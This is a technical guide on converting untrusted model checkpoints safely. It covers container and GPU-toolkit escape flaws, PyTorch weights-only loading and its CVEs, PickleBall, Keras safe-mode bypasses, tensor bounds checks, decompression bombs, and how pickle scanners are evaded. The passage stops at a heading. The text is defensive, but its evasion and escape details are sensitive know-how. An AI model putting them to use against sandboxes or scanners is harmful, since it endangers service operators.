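A container shares the host's kernel, and privileged programs on the host set it up. A flaw in either can let malicious code escape. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three such flaws in runc, the program Docker normally uses to create containers. With each flaw, an attacker could misdirect runc into exposing sensitive kernel settings or writing to them, which could lead to a full escape from the container. The flaws each scored 7.3 for severity when runc is considered alone, but Sarai expected a much higher score for networked systems such as Docker.

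These flaws probably would not have helped an attacker who supplied only a model file. According to Sarai's advisory, the attacks need a container with a custom mount configuration, and people who don't run untrusted images are not exposed. A converter built as described above runs the operator's own image with fixed mounts. But Dockerfiles, which contain the instructions Docker uses to build images, could also trigger the flaws, so a service that built the Dockerfile in a model's repository would have been exposed.

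The advisory also helps in assessing the script's settings. For two of the flaws, Sarai lists running without root and using `no-new-privileges` as mitigations. The third is harder to contain. Sarai lists rootless containers, in which runc itself runs with reduced privileges, but they block most of the unwanted writes, not all. The Linux security modules AppArmor and SELinux could not stop the full version of the third attack. An operator who runs the converter as a non-root user but leaves Docker's service running as root therefore has only part of the protection.

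The fixes are in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. The alternative runtimes crun and youki appeared to have similar flaws, so switching to one of them instead would not have been safe. The developers of LXC, an older container system, consider any container that shares the host's user accounts fundamentally insecure and do not treat escapes from one as security bugs.

Kernel flaws can affect all the runtimes. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reported on "Copy Fail", a Linux kernel flaw disclosed in 2026 that lets an attacker gain root access. An attacker inside a container can exploit a kernel flaw only if the container can reach the faulty function. If it can, an ordinary container has no second kernel to stop the attacker.

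### Why the converter should not have a GPU

A converter loses little by running without a graphics processor (GPU), and it avoids a good deal of privileged software. Conversion mostly copies numbers from one layout to another, and PyTorch can load tensors saved on a GPU into ordinary memory.

Operators commonly make a GPU available in a container by installing the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs extra programs on the host while the container starts. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in this step, CVE-2025-23266, that could give a malicious container full root access to the host. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.0 in the database entry *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* lists every version before 1.17.8 as affected.

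In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025) presented an earlier serious flaw in the toolkit, which NVIDIA had fixed in version 1.16.2. They worked with NVIDIA and the cloud companies Replicate and DigitalOcean to fix the issues they found. The Hacker News (2025) mentions another flaw, with a score of 8.3, that could have let an attacker take over the host completely.

As with runc, exploiting the July 2025 flaw required a malicious container, and a model file inside the operator's own image gives an attacker less control than that. Updating the toolkit fixes its known flaws, but leaving it off the conversion host also removes the unknown ones and the container's access to the GPU driver, a large piece of code that runs in the host's kernel.

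### Containers, gVisor and microVMs compared

Wiz's researchers concluded from these cases that a container should not be the only barrier around untrusted code. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, the company recommends at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization. Ben Sasson and Riancho also name gVisor, a Google sandbox that puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. A microVM, such as Amazon's Firecracker, is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly and runs its own Linux kernel.

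| Boundary | What handles the converter's system calls | What an attacker must break to reach the host | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | One reachable flaw in that kernel or in the software that sets up the container, or a configuration mistake | Little overhead |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel | Usually gVisor's kernel first, then the host through the smaller set of system calls left to it | Slower system calls; some programs don't run |
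| MicroVM | A guest kernel inside the virtual machine | Usually the guest kernel first, then the virtual machine software or the host's support for virtualization | Memory for a second kernel, start-up time, more work to move files in and out |

An attacker may need only one Linux kernel flaw to escape an ordinary container. In a microVM, the same flaw gives the attacker control of a guest kernel that the service will soon delete, and the attacker still needs a second, different kind of flaw to reach the host. The script's restrictions are still useful inside either sandbox because they make the attacker's first step harder.

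gVisor adds work to each system call, so it slows down programs that open thousands of small files the most. A converter reads and writes a few very large files, so the slowdown should be modest, but an operator should time it on real checkpoints before choosing gVisor. gVisor is easy to try where Docker is already in use. After installing gVisor and registering it with Docker, an operator can select it by adding `--runtime runsc` to the script.

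Using a microVM adds a risk when the host fetches the output. The guest usually writes its output to a virtual disk, and an attacker who controls the guest kernel controls every byte of that disk, including the filesystem structures. If the host mounts the disk, the host's kernel has to parse a filesystem that the attacker designed. It is safer for the guest to write the output as raw bytes, with no filesystem, and for the host to copy those bytes up to the size limit.

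For an occasional conversion, a person can get much of this protection by renting a virtual machine with no cloud permissions, running the container there and deleting the machine afterwards. A service that accepts files from strangers should run every job in gVisor or a microVM, on hosts with no tokens and no GPU.

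## Loaders that permit only listed functions

A restricted loader runs the pickle but permits only listed callables, so a malicious file is less likely to take over the converter. Hugging Face's conversion service now uses PyTorch's version, called weights-only mode.

### How weights-only mode works

When a program calls `torch.load` with `weights_only=True`, PyTorch uses its own, smaller unpickler instead of Python's. One older copy of the source file, *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, implements 34 opcodes, about half of pickle's total.

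The most important change is to GLOBAL, the opcode that fetches a callable. Python's unpickler imports whatever module the file names, and importing a module can run code. PyTorch's unpickler avoids the import by joining the module and the name into one string, such as `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2`, and looking that string up in a dictionary of permitted objects. The dictionary has no entry for `os.system`, so loading a malicious file that names it stops with an error before the function can be called.

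The other opcodes have checks of their own:

| Opcode | Python's unpickler | PyTorch's weights-only unpickler |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports any installed callable | Looks the name up in the permitted list |
| REDUCE | Calls the callable on the stack | Calls it only if it is on the list |
| NEWOBJ | Creates an instance of any class | Creates only PyTorch parameters and classes that the user has added |
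| BUILD | Sets the state of any object | Sets the state only of tensors, parameters, ordered dictionaries and user-added classes |
| APPEND | Adds to any object with a suitable method | Adds only to lists |
| STACK_GLOBAL and others that PyTorch left out | Runs them | Stops with an error |

The built-in list contains what a state dict needs. It includes PyTorch's tensor, parameter and storage types, the element types, ten functions that reassemble tensors from their storages, and a few helpers for quantized tensors and tensor subclasses. The only entries from Python's standard library are `OrderedDict` and `Counter`, two kinds of dictionary.

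### Extending the list

If a file refers to an unlisted callable, the loader raises an error that names the callable and suggests two remedies. One is to reload the file with `weights_only=False`, which uses Python's own unpickler and so can run malicious code in the file. PyTorch tells users to do this only with files from a trusted source, but its documentation also recommends it for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object. A service that accepts files from strangers can't safely use this remedy.

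The other remedy is to add the callable to the list. Many training programs, for example, save their settings in an `argparse.Namespace`, a simple Python class. An operator who has reviewed that class can permit it for a single load:

```python
import argparse
import torch
from torch.serialization import (
    get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint, safe_globals)

path = "/in/model.bin"
print(get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint(path))   # names not yet permitted

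with safe_globals([argparse.Namespace]):
    data = torch.load(path, map_location="cpu", weights_only=True)
```

The first function finds the names without loading the model, but it can miss types that the pickle builds as it runs, such as NumPy's element types. A user who permits every reported name may still get an error about `numpy.dtypes.Float32DType` and have to add that too.

Permitting a function lets the file call it during loading with arguments the attacker chose. According to PyTorch, permitting a class lets the file create instances and set their state, which may run the class's `__setstate__` method. A reviewer therefore has to read the code, not just the name, and work out what it could do with the worst possible arguments. For example, Python's `getattr` only fetches an attribute of an object, but a file that can call it can reach objects that aren't on the list. Kellas and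 colleagues cite research by Huang and others on defeating restricted unpicklers, and report that those attacks become much harder when the loader forbids chains of attribute lookups. Permitting `getattr` would allow those chains even in a loader that otherwise forbids them.

The `with` block in the example removes the permission when it ends, whereas `add_safe_globals` leaves it in place for every later load in the same process. Libraries can also add to the list. For example, NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* documents a function that registers the classes of Megatron Core, a library for training large models. The list can therefore depend on which libraries a program has imported and set up, so a converter that imports only PyTorch and safetensors is easier to review. `get_safe_globals` shows what the program or its libraries have added.

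### The default, and the files it refuses

PyTorch's developers added the `weights_only` option in version 1.13 in 2022, but left it off by default. The commit, PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load` (#86812)*, let users turn it on everywhere with the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`. It became the default in version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues date that release to November 2024, but PyTorch (2025) announced it on 29 January 2025. According to the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki in *BC-Breaking Change*, the nightly test builds had the change first, so the earlier date may refer to them. The notice cites, as one reason for the change, a recent attack in which an intern at ByteDance disrupted training on a large cluster, partly by putting malicious code in checkpoints.

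The default applies only when the calling program doesn't set `weights_only` itself, and some libraries turn the restriction off because their models need unlisted callables. Kellas and colleagues give the example of flair, a text-processing library. One of its models, which finds names in English text, has been downloaded over a million times, and flair's loading function disables the restriction to open it. A converter should therefore call `torch.load` directly with `weights_only=True`. Also setting the environment variable to 1 overrides any library that turns the restriction off.

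Kellas and colleagues measured how often the restriction blocks model files in the 1,500 most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle. They could download and trace the files of 1,426. In 219 of these (15.4%), at least one file used a callable outside PyTorch's default list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Only 36 callables, many of them from NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers library, caused all the refusals, so an operator could review the common ones once and reuse the decision.

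The 15.4% figure is a rough guide to how many models a converter would fail on. The researchers compared names without loading the files, so they would have missed failures with other causes, such as an unsupported opcode. But they also counted a whole repository as refused if any one file was. Some fine-tuned models come with a pickle of training settings that a converter doesn't need, and that file alone could get a repository counted as refused even if its weights loaded normally.

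### Two flaws in the mode itself

Weights-only mode has had at least two serious flaws, both found by the researcher Ji'an Zhou:

| | CVE-2025-32434 | CVE-2026-24747 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 18 April 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Affected versions | 2.5.1 and earlier | All before 2.10.0 |
| Fixed in | 2.6.0 | 2.10.0 |
| Severity | 9.3 out of 10 | 8.8 out of 10 |
| Effect | Runs the attacker's code | Corrupts memory and may run the attacker's code |

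OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, confirms that the first flaw worked with `weights_only=True` but doesn't explain how. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) links to the commit that fixed it, and a truncated title in Dependabot's *Bump torch from 1.13.1 to 2.6.0 in /examples/data_science/pytorch/basic-example* begins "Prevent legacy_load when weights", so the attacker's file probably made PyTorch use its loading code for an older file format, where the restriction did not fully apply. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces an advisory in which Zhou pointed out that PyTorch's security page had described the mode as safe, so people were relying on it to load untrusted files safely.

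Hugging Face's converter was probably exposed. It had adopted `weights_only=True` by about June 2024, but every PyTorch release available then had the flaw, and version 2.6 didn't come out until seven months later. A malicious model could therefore still have run code in the same environment as the bot's token, unless another part of the service prevented it.

The second flaw did not depend on any unlisted callable. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) gives two causes. The unpickler applied SETITEM, the opcode that stores a value under a key, to objects other than dictionaries, and it did not compare the declared size of a storage with the data in the archive. The first mistake is visible in the older copy of the source, where the code for APPEND checks that the target is a list but the code for SETITEM assigns to whatever is on the stack. Tensors also accept assignment by position, so a file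 could write into a tensor's memory. If the storage was smaller than its declared size, such a write might land outside it.

Some users get PyTorch updates late. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still listed PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, the versions packaged in two Debian releases, as vulnerable. An operator who installs PyTorch from a Linux distribution should check the package's version and security notes before relying on the mode.

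PyTorch's developers had warned about this kind of problem in October 2025, when they added to the documentation that weights-only mode doesn't prevent denial of service and might still allow memory corruption. They also warned that a file can load without trouble and cause damage later. In their example, a file contains two ordinary tensors, one holding positions and the other holding values. If a program combines them into a sparse tensor, which stores only the non-zero entries, false positions can make the program read or write outside the tensor's memory. A converter can reduce this risk by copying the tensors without combining them.

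A restricted loader should run inside the isolated converter because an attacker may find a third flaw in the loader. The operator still needs PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, since an old version kept for compatibility would contain both known flaws.

### PickleBall: working out the list from source code

PyTorch's list suits state dicts but excludes many models that other libraries save as whole objects. PickleBall, a loader by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list for each type of model. It analyzes the library's source code, which the user has to trust, to determine which callables a benign file would need.

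The analysis starts from the model's class and keeps a queue of classes to examine. If a class defines `__reduce__`, PickleBall permits the file to import and call the function that this method returns, and adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue. Otherwise, PickleBall permits the file to import the class, and adds its subclasses and attribute types to the queue. The analysis ends when the queue is empty.

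Kellas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small library. Its `Model` class has one attribute, `weights`, of type `Tensor`. The `Tensor` class defines a `__reduce__` method that returns the function `read_weights_to_tensor` and a file name. Applied to this library, the rules produce:

| Class examined | What PickleBall permits | What joins the queue |
|---|---|---|
| `Model` | Importing `Model` | `Tensor` |
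| `Tensor` | Importing and calling `read_weights_to_tensor` | The type of the file name, an ordinary string |

Neither list includes `os.system`, so a pickle that references it won't load. However, the permitted function opens whichever file the pickle specifies, so an attacker could make it open something other than weights.

PickleBall's second part replaces Python's pickle module while the model loads. PyTorch stops loading when it reaches an unlisted callable, whereas PickleBall puts a stub object in the callable's place and continues. The stub only raises a security error if the program uses it. This helps with files that contain leftover training data, because the model may never use that data. PickleBall also prevents the file from changing an object's recorded name, so an attacker can't disguise one callable as another that the policy allows.

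The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Scanners had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the researchers wrote the other two to evade scanners. A benign model passed if it loaded and gave the same output for a test input as it did without PickleBall.

| | PickleBall | PyTorch's weights-only mode |
|---|---|---|
| Benign models accepted | 201 of 252 (79.8%) | 157 of 252 (62.3%) |
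| Malicious models blocked | 84 of 84 | 84 of 84 |

PyTorch's mode loaded every benign model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four, which were flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. The comparison is slightly unfair to PickleBall, which had to load and run each model, while PyTorch's mode only had to load it. Two speech models from MeloTTS passed under PyTorch's mode but failed under PickleBall when they opened a second pickle during use.

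PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files, but these used obviously dangerous functions and were not designed to get past it. The test therefore doesn't measure how well PickleBall would block files made by someone who had studied its lists.

PickleBall increased loading time by an average of 2.62% compared with the version of Python's unpickler written in Python. Programs normally use a faster version written in C, so the real slowdown would be larger, though it hardly matters for a one-time conversion. Working out a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, but the researchers had to edit the source of five of the 16 libraries before their tool could analyse it.

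PickleBall refused 51 benign models, 44 of which were YOLO models. It loaded only 4 of 12 YOLOv5 models and 15 of 51 YOLOv11 models. Kellas and colleagues attribute the refusals to inconsistent names. For example, a policy might permit `yolov5.models.common.Conv` while the file calls the same class `models.common.Conv`. Qin and colleagues instead point to customized or risky callables in these models, including `getattr`. Both explanations may be right, for different models. An operator could solve the naming problem safely by treating the two names as one, but permitting `getattr` would weaken the loader for every file.

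PickleBall still lets a file call permitted functions in any order and with any arguments. Kellas and colleagues compare this to return-to-libc attacks, in which an attacker who can't add new code to a program misuses functions it already has. They know of no such attack on a model loader's list, but they leave open whether one is possible. The lists are longer than any single model needs. The YOLOv11 policy, for example, permits 1,816 imports, but the test models used 63. The policies permit far fewer calls, between 61 and 64 functions for each library.

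### Keras safe mode

Keras, a neural network library, has a restricted mode called safe mode for loading its own format. A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive containing a description of the model in `config.json` and the weights in an HDF5 file. To load the model, Keras creates each layer listed in the description. A `Lambda` layer can store compiled Python code in the description. Safe mode is on by default and blocks that code from loading.

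This blocks one known danger, but `config.json` also names other classes and functions for Keras to use. Attackers found several ways to exploit that, according to the public vulnerability records:

| Record | Affected versions of Keras 3 | What a malicious file could do in safe mode |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 | Before 3.9.0 | Name any Python function in `config.json` and have Keras call it |
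| CVE-2025-8747 | 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 | Run code by misusing functions that the first fix still allowed |
| CVE-2025-9906 | Before 3.11.0 | Call Keras's own function for turning safe mode off |
| CVE-2025-9905 | Before 3.11.3 | Run `Lambda` code from an older `.h5` file, because Keras ignored the setting for that format |
| CVE-2026-0897 | 3.0.0 to 3.13.0 | Exhaust memory by declaring an enormous array |
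| CVE-2026-1669 | 3.0.0 to 3.13.1 | Read other files on the computer through HDF5 references |

The second and third flaws are real examples of the misuse that Kellas and colleagues worried about. The first fix stopped files from naming arbitrary functions, but functions inside Keras were enough to do harm. The two flaws from 2026 don't involve calling functions, so a better list of permitted functions wouldn't have prevented them.

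### Files that refer to other files

HDF5 stores arrays in groups, which work like folders. A group can also contain external links, which point to objects in other HDF5 files. An array can store its numbers in a separate file or combine arrays from several files (a virtual dataset). All three features have legitimate uses in large scientific datasets, but they also let a model's author choose which path the loading program opens.

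ONNX similarly keeps the weights of larger models in separate files, because the encoding of its model files has a limit of two gigabytes. For each tensor stored this way, the model file records a path, a starting position and a length. Versions of the ONNX library before 1.13.0 accepted paths that led outside the model's folder, such as `../../../etc/passwd` (CVE-2022-25882). The fix was incomplete, and versions up to 1.15.0 still had the problem (CVE-2024-27318).

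In a conversion service, these references can leak private files without a network connection. If the converter follows one to a private file, it copies the file's bytes into a tensor, which the publisher later releases to the public. Comparing the source with the output may not catch this, because a second reader that follows the same reference in a similar environment will find the same bytes. The rule against secrets in the converter must therefore also cover the files in the operator's own image.

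The safest rule is to reject HDF5 files that contain external references, since ordinary model weights don't need them. A service can't reject all external references in ONNX files, because large ONNX models depend on them. It can accept a reference that is a plain file name with no folder, have the fetcher download that file from the same revision and record its digest, and mount the file read-only beside the model. It should reject links and any path outside the model's folder.

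### Reading the arrays directly

In the Keras attacks that ran code, the danger came from rebuilding the model. A converter doesn't need the rebuilt model. It can take the HDF5 file out of the `.keras` archive, read the arrays with a general HDF5 library and never give `config.json` to Keras. With the Python library h5py, the core of such a reader is short:

```python
import h5py

MAX_BYTES = 8 * 2**30            # largest single array accepted

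def arrays(group, prefix="", depth=0):
    if depth > 16:
        raise ValueError("groups nested too deeply")
    for name in group:
        link = group.get(name, getlink=True)
        if not isinstance(link, h5py.HardLink):
            raise ValueError("soft or external link")
        item = group[name]
        if isinstance(item, h5py.Group):
            yield from arrays(item, prefix + name + "/", depth + 1)
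        elif isinstance(item, h5py.Dataset):
            if item.external or item.is_virtual:
                raise ValueError("array depends on other data")
            if item.dtype.kind not in "fiub":
                raise ValueError("not a plain numeric array")
            if item.nbytes > MAX_BYTES:
                raise ValueError("array too large")
            yield prefix + name, item
```

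The function examines each link before following it and checks each array's declared size before reading its numbers. It also needs a limit on the total size, because a file can declare thousands of arrays that are each just small enough to pass the check. HDF5 is a large C library that may have memory flaws, so this reader also runs in isolation.

Since version 1.16.3, released in 2019, `numpy.load` has by default rejected object arrays, which contain pickled data. A converter should still set `allow_pickle=False` explicitly and stop if an object array raises an error. An `.npz` file is an archive of several arrays, and NumPy reads each one only when the program accesses it. The converter should therefore read every array before it writes any output, so that it doesn't discover an object array partway through.

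Reading arrays directly works when the file stores plain numbers under names that the converter can interpret. But Keras 3 may store a layer's weights under a name such as `layers/dense/vars/0`, which doesn't indicate whether they are the main weights or the bias. The converter can read `config.json` as ordinary JSON text to find out which layer the name refers to, without letting Keras create anything. Some models also store numbers in a compressed or quantized form that only their own library can decode. A direct copy keeps that form, so the result is safe to open, but a program that expects ordinary weights can't use it.

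## Reading a pickle without running it

A converter can read the numbers in a PyTorch checkpoint directly, as it can with HDF5, but the tensors' names and shapes are in `data.pkl`, along with the function calls that make pickle dangerous. A parsing converter reads the opcodes in that file as data and records the name and arguments of each function that Python would import and call.

### From opcodes to a tensor

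In an ordinary state dict, each tensor needs one main call, to the PyTorch function `_rebuild_tensor_v2`. An error trace in PyTorch's *Add FakeTensor support to torch._utils._rebuild_tensor (#108186)* shows that the function takes a storage, an offset, a size (the tensor's shape), a stride, and some training details that a converter can ignore. The storage argument is a persistent ID. According to comments in boostr, a Rust library that reads these files, the ID contains the word "storage", an element type, the name of a file in `data/`, a device, and the number of elements.

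pt-loader is a small Rust program that reads checkpoints this way and writes safetensors. Its test code builds a tiny checkpoint with one tensor, `layer.weight`, which has two rows and two columns:

| Opcodes and values in the file | What the parser records |
|---|---|
| EMPTY_DICT, MARK | An empty dictionary, and the place where its entries begin |
| `layer.weight` | The tensor's name |
| GLOBAL `torch._utils _rebuild_tensor_v2` | The function's name, as text |
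| `storage`, GLOBAL `torch FloatStorage`, `0`, `cpu`, 4, TUPLE | Five values that describe a storage |
| BINPERSID | A reference to storage `0`, with four 32-bit numbers |
| 0, (2, 2), (2, 1), false, none, TUPLE | Offset 0, shape [2, 2], strides [2, 1] and two training details |
| REDUCE | A description of a tensor, because the function's name is one the parser recognises |
| SETITEMS, STOP | A dictionary with one entry |

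The parser then opens `data/0`, which holds 16 bytes encoding the numbers 1 to 4, and copies the bytes into the output under the name `layer.weight`. It needs neither PyTorch nor Python's unpickler. *LOADING TORCH MODEL DETAILS* traces the same steps for a real language model's token embeddings, the table of numbers that represents its vocabulary.

A second test in pt-loader replaces the pickle with a call to `os.system`. The test passes only if the conversion stops with an error.

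A parser never creates the objects that a file describes, so it can read some files that restricted loaders reject. In the PickleBall tests, for example, weights-only mode rejected the YOLO models. The parser pt-loader, whose usage example is a YOLO file, can record such an object as a class name with its data attached. A parser still has to find the tensors inside the object, and their arrangement differs between libraries.

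### Checking that a tensor stays inside its storage

A parser has to apply the offset, shape and strides itself. Fleuret's *Tensor internals* explains that the offset is the position of the tensor's first value in the storage. Each dimension's stride is the number of positions to move when that dimension's index rises by one.

An attacker can choose all of these numbers, so the parser has to check that the tensor's furthest value lies inside the storage. An index runs from 0 to one less than the dimension's size, and positions also count from 0. For a tensor with at least one value and no negative numbers in its description, the test is:

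```
offset + sum of (size - 1) × stride over all dimensions < storage length
```

Take a storage of six elements and a tensor with offset 0 and shape [2, 3]:

| Strides | Positions in row 1 | Positions in row 2 | Furthest position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1] | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 | Passes, since 5 is below 6 |
| [4, 1] | 0, 1, 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 | Fails, since 6 is not below 6 |

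With strides of [4, 1], the last value would be read from memory past the end of the storage. A converter without this check could copy private data from its own memory into a tensor that the publisher would then release.

In Python, the test is short:

```python
def fits(length, offset, shape, strides):
    if len(shape) != len(strides):
        return False
    if min([offset, *shape, *strides]) < 0:
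        return False
    if 0 in shape:                    # an empty tensor reads nothing
        return offset <= length
    last = offset + sum((n - 1) * s for n, s in zip(shape, strides))
    return last < length
```

The `length` must be the storage file's size in bytes divided by the size of one element. The pickle also declares a length, but an attacker can choose that number. pt-loader compares the two and stops if the file is too short. The lack of this comparison contributed to the second flaw in PyTorch's weights-only mode.

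Many languages, unlike Python, use fixed-size integers, so multiplying two huge numbers can wrap around to a small result that passes the test. pt-loader avoids this by calculating each tensor's byte range with operations that report an error on overflow.

The bounds test doesn't limit the size of the output, because a stride can be zero. A tensor with shape [1000000, 1000000] and strides [0, 0] repeats the value at position 0 a trillion times. It passes the test but would take up four terabytes when written out as 32-bit numbers. The converter also needs a limit on the output size, calculated as the number of elements multiplied by the element size.

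By default, pt-loader accepts only contiguous tensors, whose values follow one another in row order. This excludes zero-stride tricks, but also some legitimate tensors. For example, PyTorch transposes a matrix by swapping its sizes and strides without moving its values. Transposing the valid tensor above gives shape [3, 2] and strides [1, 3], so it is no longer contiguous. An operator can turn off the requirement, but version 0.1.1 of pt-loader then ignores the strides and copies the values in storage order. The transposed tensor would have the right shape but many values in the wrong places, so the requirement should stay on.

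### Decompression bombs and other size attacks

A parser doesn't run the attacker's code, but a hostile file can still exhaust its memory. One way is a decompression bomb, a small compressed file that becomes enormous when unpacked. The usual ZIP compression method can shrink repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a four-megabyte entry can expand to about four gigabytes.

Because PyTorch doesn't compress its archives, a converter can reject any compressed entry and lose few legitimate files. If it accepts compressed entries, it should count the bytes as it decompresses each one and stop at a set limit. It should also keep a running total and limit it for the whole archive, because an attacker can include many entries that each stay just below the per-entry limit.

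Version 0.1.3 of pt-loader has these default limits:

| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Archive | 4 GiB |
| Pickle stream | 64 MiB |
| One tensor | 1 GiB |
| Number of tensors | 4,096 |

The limits help only if the program checks them early enough. In version 0.1.1, pt-loader unpacks all of `data.pkl` into memory before comparing its size with the limit. The tensor limit doesn't cover storages, so a tensor with one value can refer to a storage that expands to many gigabytes. An operator should check whether the version they install still works this way. The container's memory limit would stop such a job in any case.

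anamnesis, another Rust library, is designed to check limits before it reserves memory. A program can cap the largest single allocation, the total, and the number of items. Apart from some built-in caps, including one on the pickle's size, these limits are off unless the program sets them, and the limit on the compression ratio is for NumPy's `.npz` archives. The library also has a separate error for a pickle that names a callable outside its PyTorch list, so a service can tell a suspicious file from a damaged one.

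A small pickle can also expand into a large amount of data without compression. The pickle reader in Candle, Hugging Face's machine-learning framework for Rust, is candle_core's *pickle.rs*, and it makes a full copy of an object whenever it stores the object in the memo or fetches it. If a pickle repeatedly pairs an object with itself, the amount of data doubles each time, so 40 repetitions produce about a trillion copies from a couple of hundred bytes. Python's unpickler uses little memory because it stores two references to the same object. A parser can do the same, or limit the total number of values it creates.

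### How the parsers differ

Burn, another Rust framework, reads PyTorch files through burn_store's *reader.rs*. The published versions of the three readers handle unusual files differently:

| | pt-loader | candle_core | burn_store |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch files from before version 1.6 | Refuses them | Refuses them | Reads them |
| Two `data.pkl` files in one archive | Refuses the archive | Reads both and combines the tensors | Reads one |
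| Limit on the size of `data.pkl` | Yes | No | No |
| Big-endian numbers (most significant byte first) | No check in version 0.1.1 | No check | Refuses them if it finds the marker file |

The second row shows a parser differential, where two programs read different content from the same file. An attacker could put harmless weights in one `data.pkl` and altered weights in the other, and the service's reader would determine which were loaded. Refusing the archive is safest, since a legitimate PyTorch file has only one `data.pkl`.

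A parser can also produce incomplete output without reporting an error. When candle_core can't interpret a tensor, it leaves the tensor out and continues, sometimes after printing a warning. This is convenient for a developer inspecting a file, but a conversion service needs the parser to return an error.

This version of candle_core also appears to have a bug. The pickle gives a tensor's offset in elements, but the code seems to skip that number of bytes. For a tensor that starts at element 6 of a storage of 32-bit numbers, it would skip 6 bytes instead of 24 and read the wrong values. Many tensors have an offset of zero, so simple tests would not reveal the error.

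Mistakes like these are a good reason to compare the output with that of a second reader. But all three Rust readers open the archive with the `zip` library, so a flaw in that library could affect two of them in the same way. A Python reader that uses Python's own ZIP module would be more independent. It could use `pickletools.genops`, a standard function that lists opcodes without running them, which Hugging Face uses in its scanner.

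pt-loader is still young. Version 0.1.4 carries a notice that its interface and behaviour may change without backward compatibility, and its main functions have already changed since version 0.1.1. The Python package of version 0.1.1 has a signed record that links it to a particular commit in pt-loader's public repository. This helps an operator confirm where the package came from, but doesn't show that anyone has reviewed the code. It is best to review one version, fix it by digest and test it on known checkpoints before using it in a service.

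Version 0.1.1 of pt-loader converts 16-bit floating-point numbers to 32-bit ones. This loses no information but doubles the size of those tensors, and the verifier must widen the source values in the same way before comparing digests. The program also writes a second file, `model.yaml`, which contains text from the untrusted checkpoint. A service that quarantines jobs with extra output files would quarantine every conversion. In version 0.1.3, an operator can avoid this by turning off the `include_metadata` option.

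### Files that parsers cannot convert

Several kinds of honest checkpoint are beyond some or all of these parsers:

- Some use an unsupported element type. pt-loader supports ten types and candle_core six. Neither list includes complex numbers or 8-bit floating point.
- Some contain tensors that PyTorch rebuilds with other functions, such as quantized or sparse tensors, or arrays that PyTorch pickled through NumPy.
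- Some hold a whole model object. burn_store's comments warn of limited support for these because they refer to Python code.
- Some are too large for the default limits. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights takes up about 14 GB, so an operator would have to raise pt-loader's 4 GiB limit unless the publisher had split the model into small enough files.

For a file that a parser refuses, the operator can try a restricted loader in the same isolated container.

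### What scanners look for

A scanner also reads the pickle without running it, but it produces a report instead of tensors. Three widely used scanners judge a file mainly by the names of the callables it imports:

- ModelScan uses a denylist, which names dangerous callables. A file can pass if it uses something that isn't on the list.
- Fickling uses an allowlist and reports everything else. Its default list permits only a few of Python's built-in types, such as `set` and `bool`, so it reports nearly every model.
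- PickleScan uses both kinds of list. Hugging Face runs it on uploaded files.

Hugging Face displays each pickle's imports next to the file and highlights those that look suspicious. It also scans uploads with the antivirus program ClamAV, which doesn't detect pickle attacks.

A callable's name often isn't enough to tell whether a file is malicious, because benign models also use risky callables such as `getattr`. Qin and colleagues examined 21 recent files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious in them. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used `getattr` to fetch parts of the model.

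Scanners can also miss attacks. A scanner uses its own code to find the pickle streams in a file, and it may look in different places from the framework that later loads the file. Qin and colleagues tried seven files that other researchers had built to exploit such mismatches, and none of the three scanners could scan any of them. A service must therefore not treat a failed scan as a clean result.

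The same researchers found a weakness in how scanners handle Python's extension registry, a table that lets a pickle refer to callables by number. A pickle can change the table before using a number from it, so the dangerous name never appears as an ordinary import. ModelScan did not flag either test file. Fickling failed to read them, and PickleScan flagged them because they imported an unfamiliar module.

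### How DITTO analyses context

Qin and colleagues, who work at two universities in Montreal and at the universities of Liverpool and Calgary, built DITTO to judge how a file uses a callable as well as which one it names. DITTO has four steps:

1. The machine-learning framework opens the file in its usual way. DITTO intercepts each pickle stream just before the framework would run it, which avoids the problem of looking in the wrong place.
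2. DITTO emulates the pickle machine. It carries out routine opcodes, but replaces the results of sensitive imports, calls and changes to objects with symbols. Each symbol records the operation and the values that produced it.
3. It discards steps that involve only callables on PyTorch's weights-only list. It keeps the remaining sensitive steps and everything they depend on, which reduces the average record from 2,995 steps to 404.
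4. It sends the shortened record to a large language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model describes how the file uses each suspicious callable and labels the file "likely benign" or "likely malicious".

For one malicious file, DITTO reduced 258 steps to two. The remaining two showed a call to `eval`, which runs text as Python code, on a string the attacker had supplied. For a YOLO model, DITTO's record showed `getattr` fetching a standard method from part of the network, and DITTO labelled the file benign.

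DITTO's first step gives the untrusted file to the framework's archive-reading code, so that step also needs an isolated container. By default, DITTO sends the record to an outside company that runs the language model. An isolated container can't send it, so a separate process would have to, or the operator could run the language model locally.

### Error rates on 1,051 files

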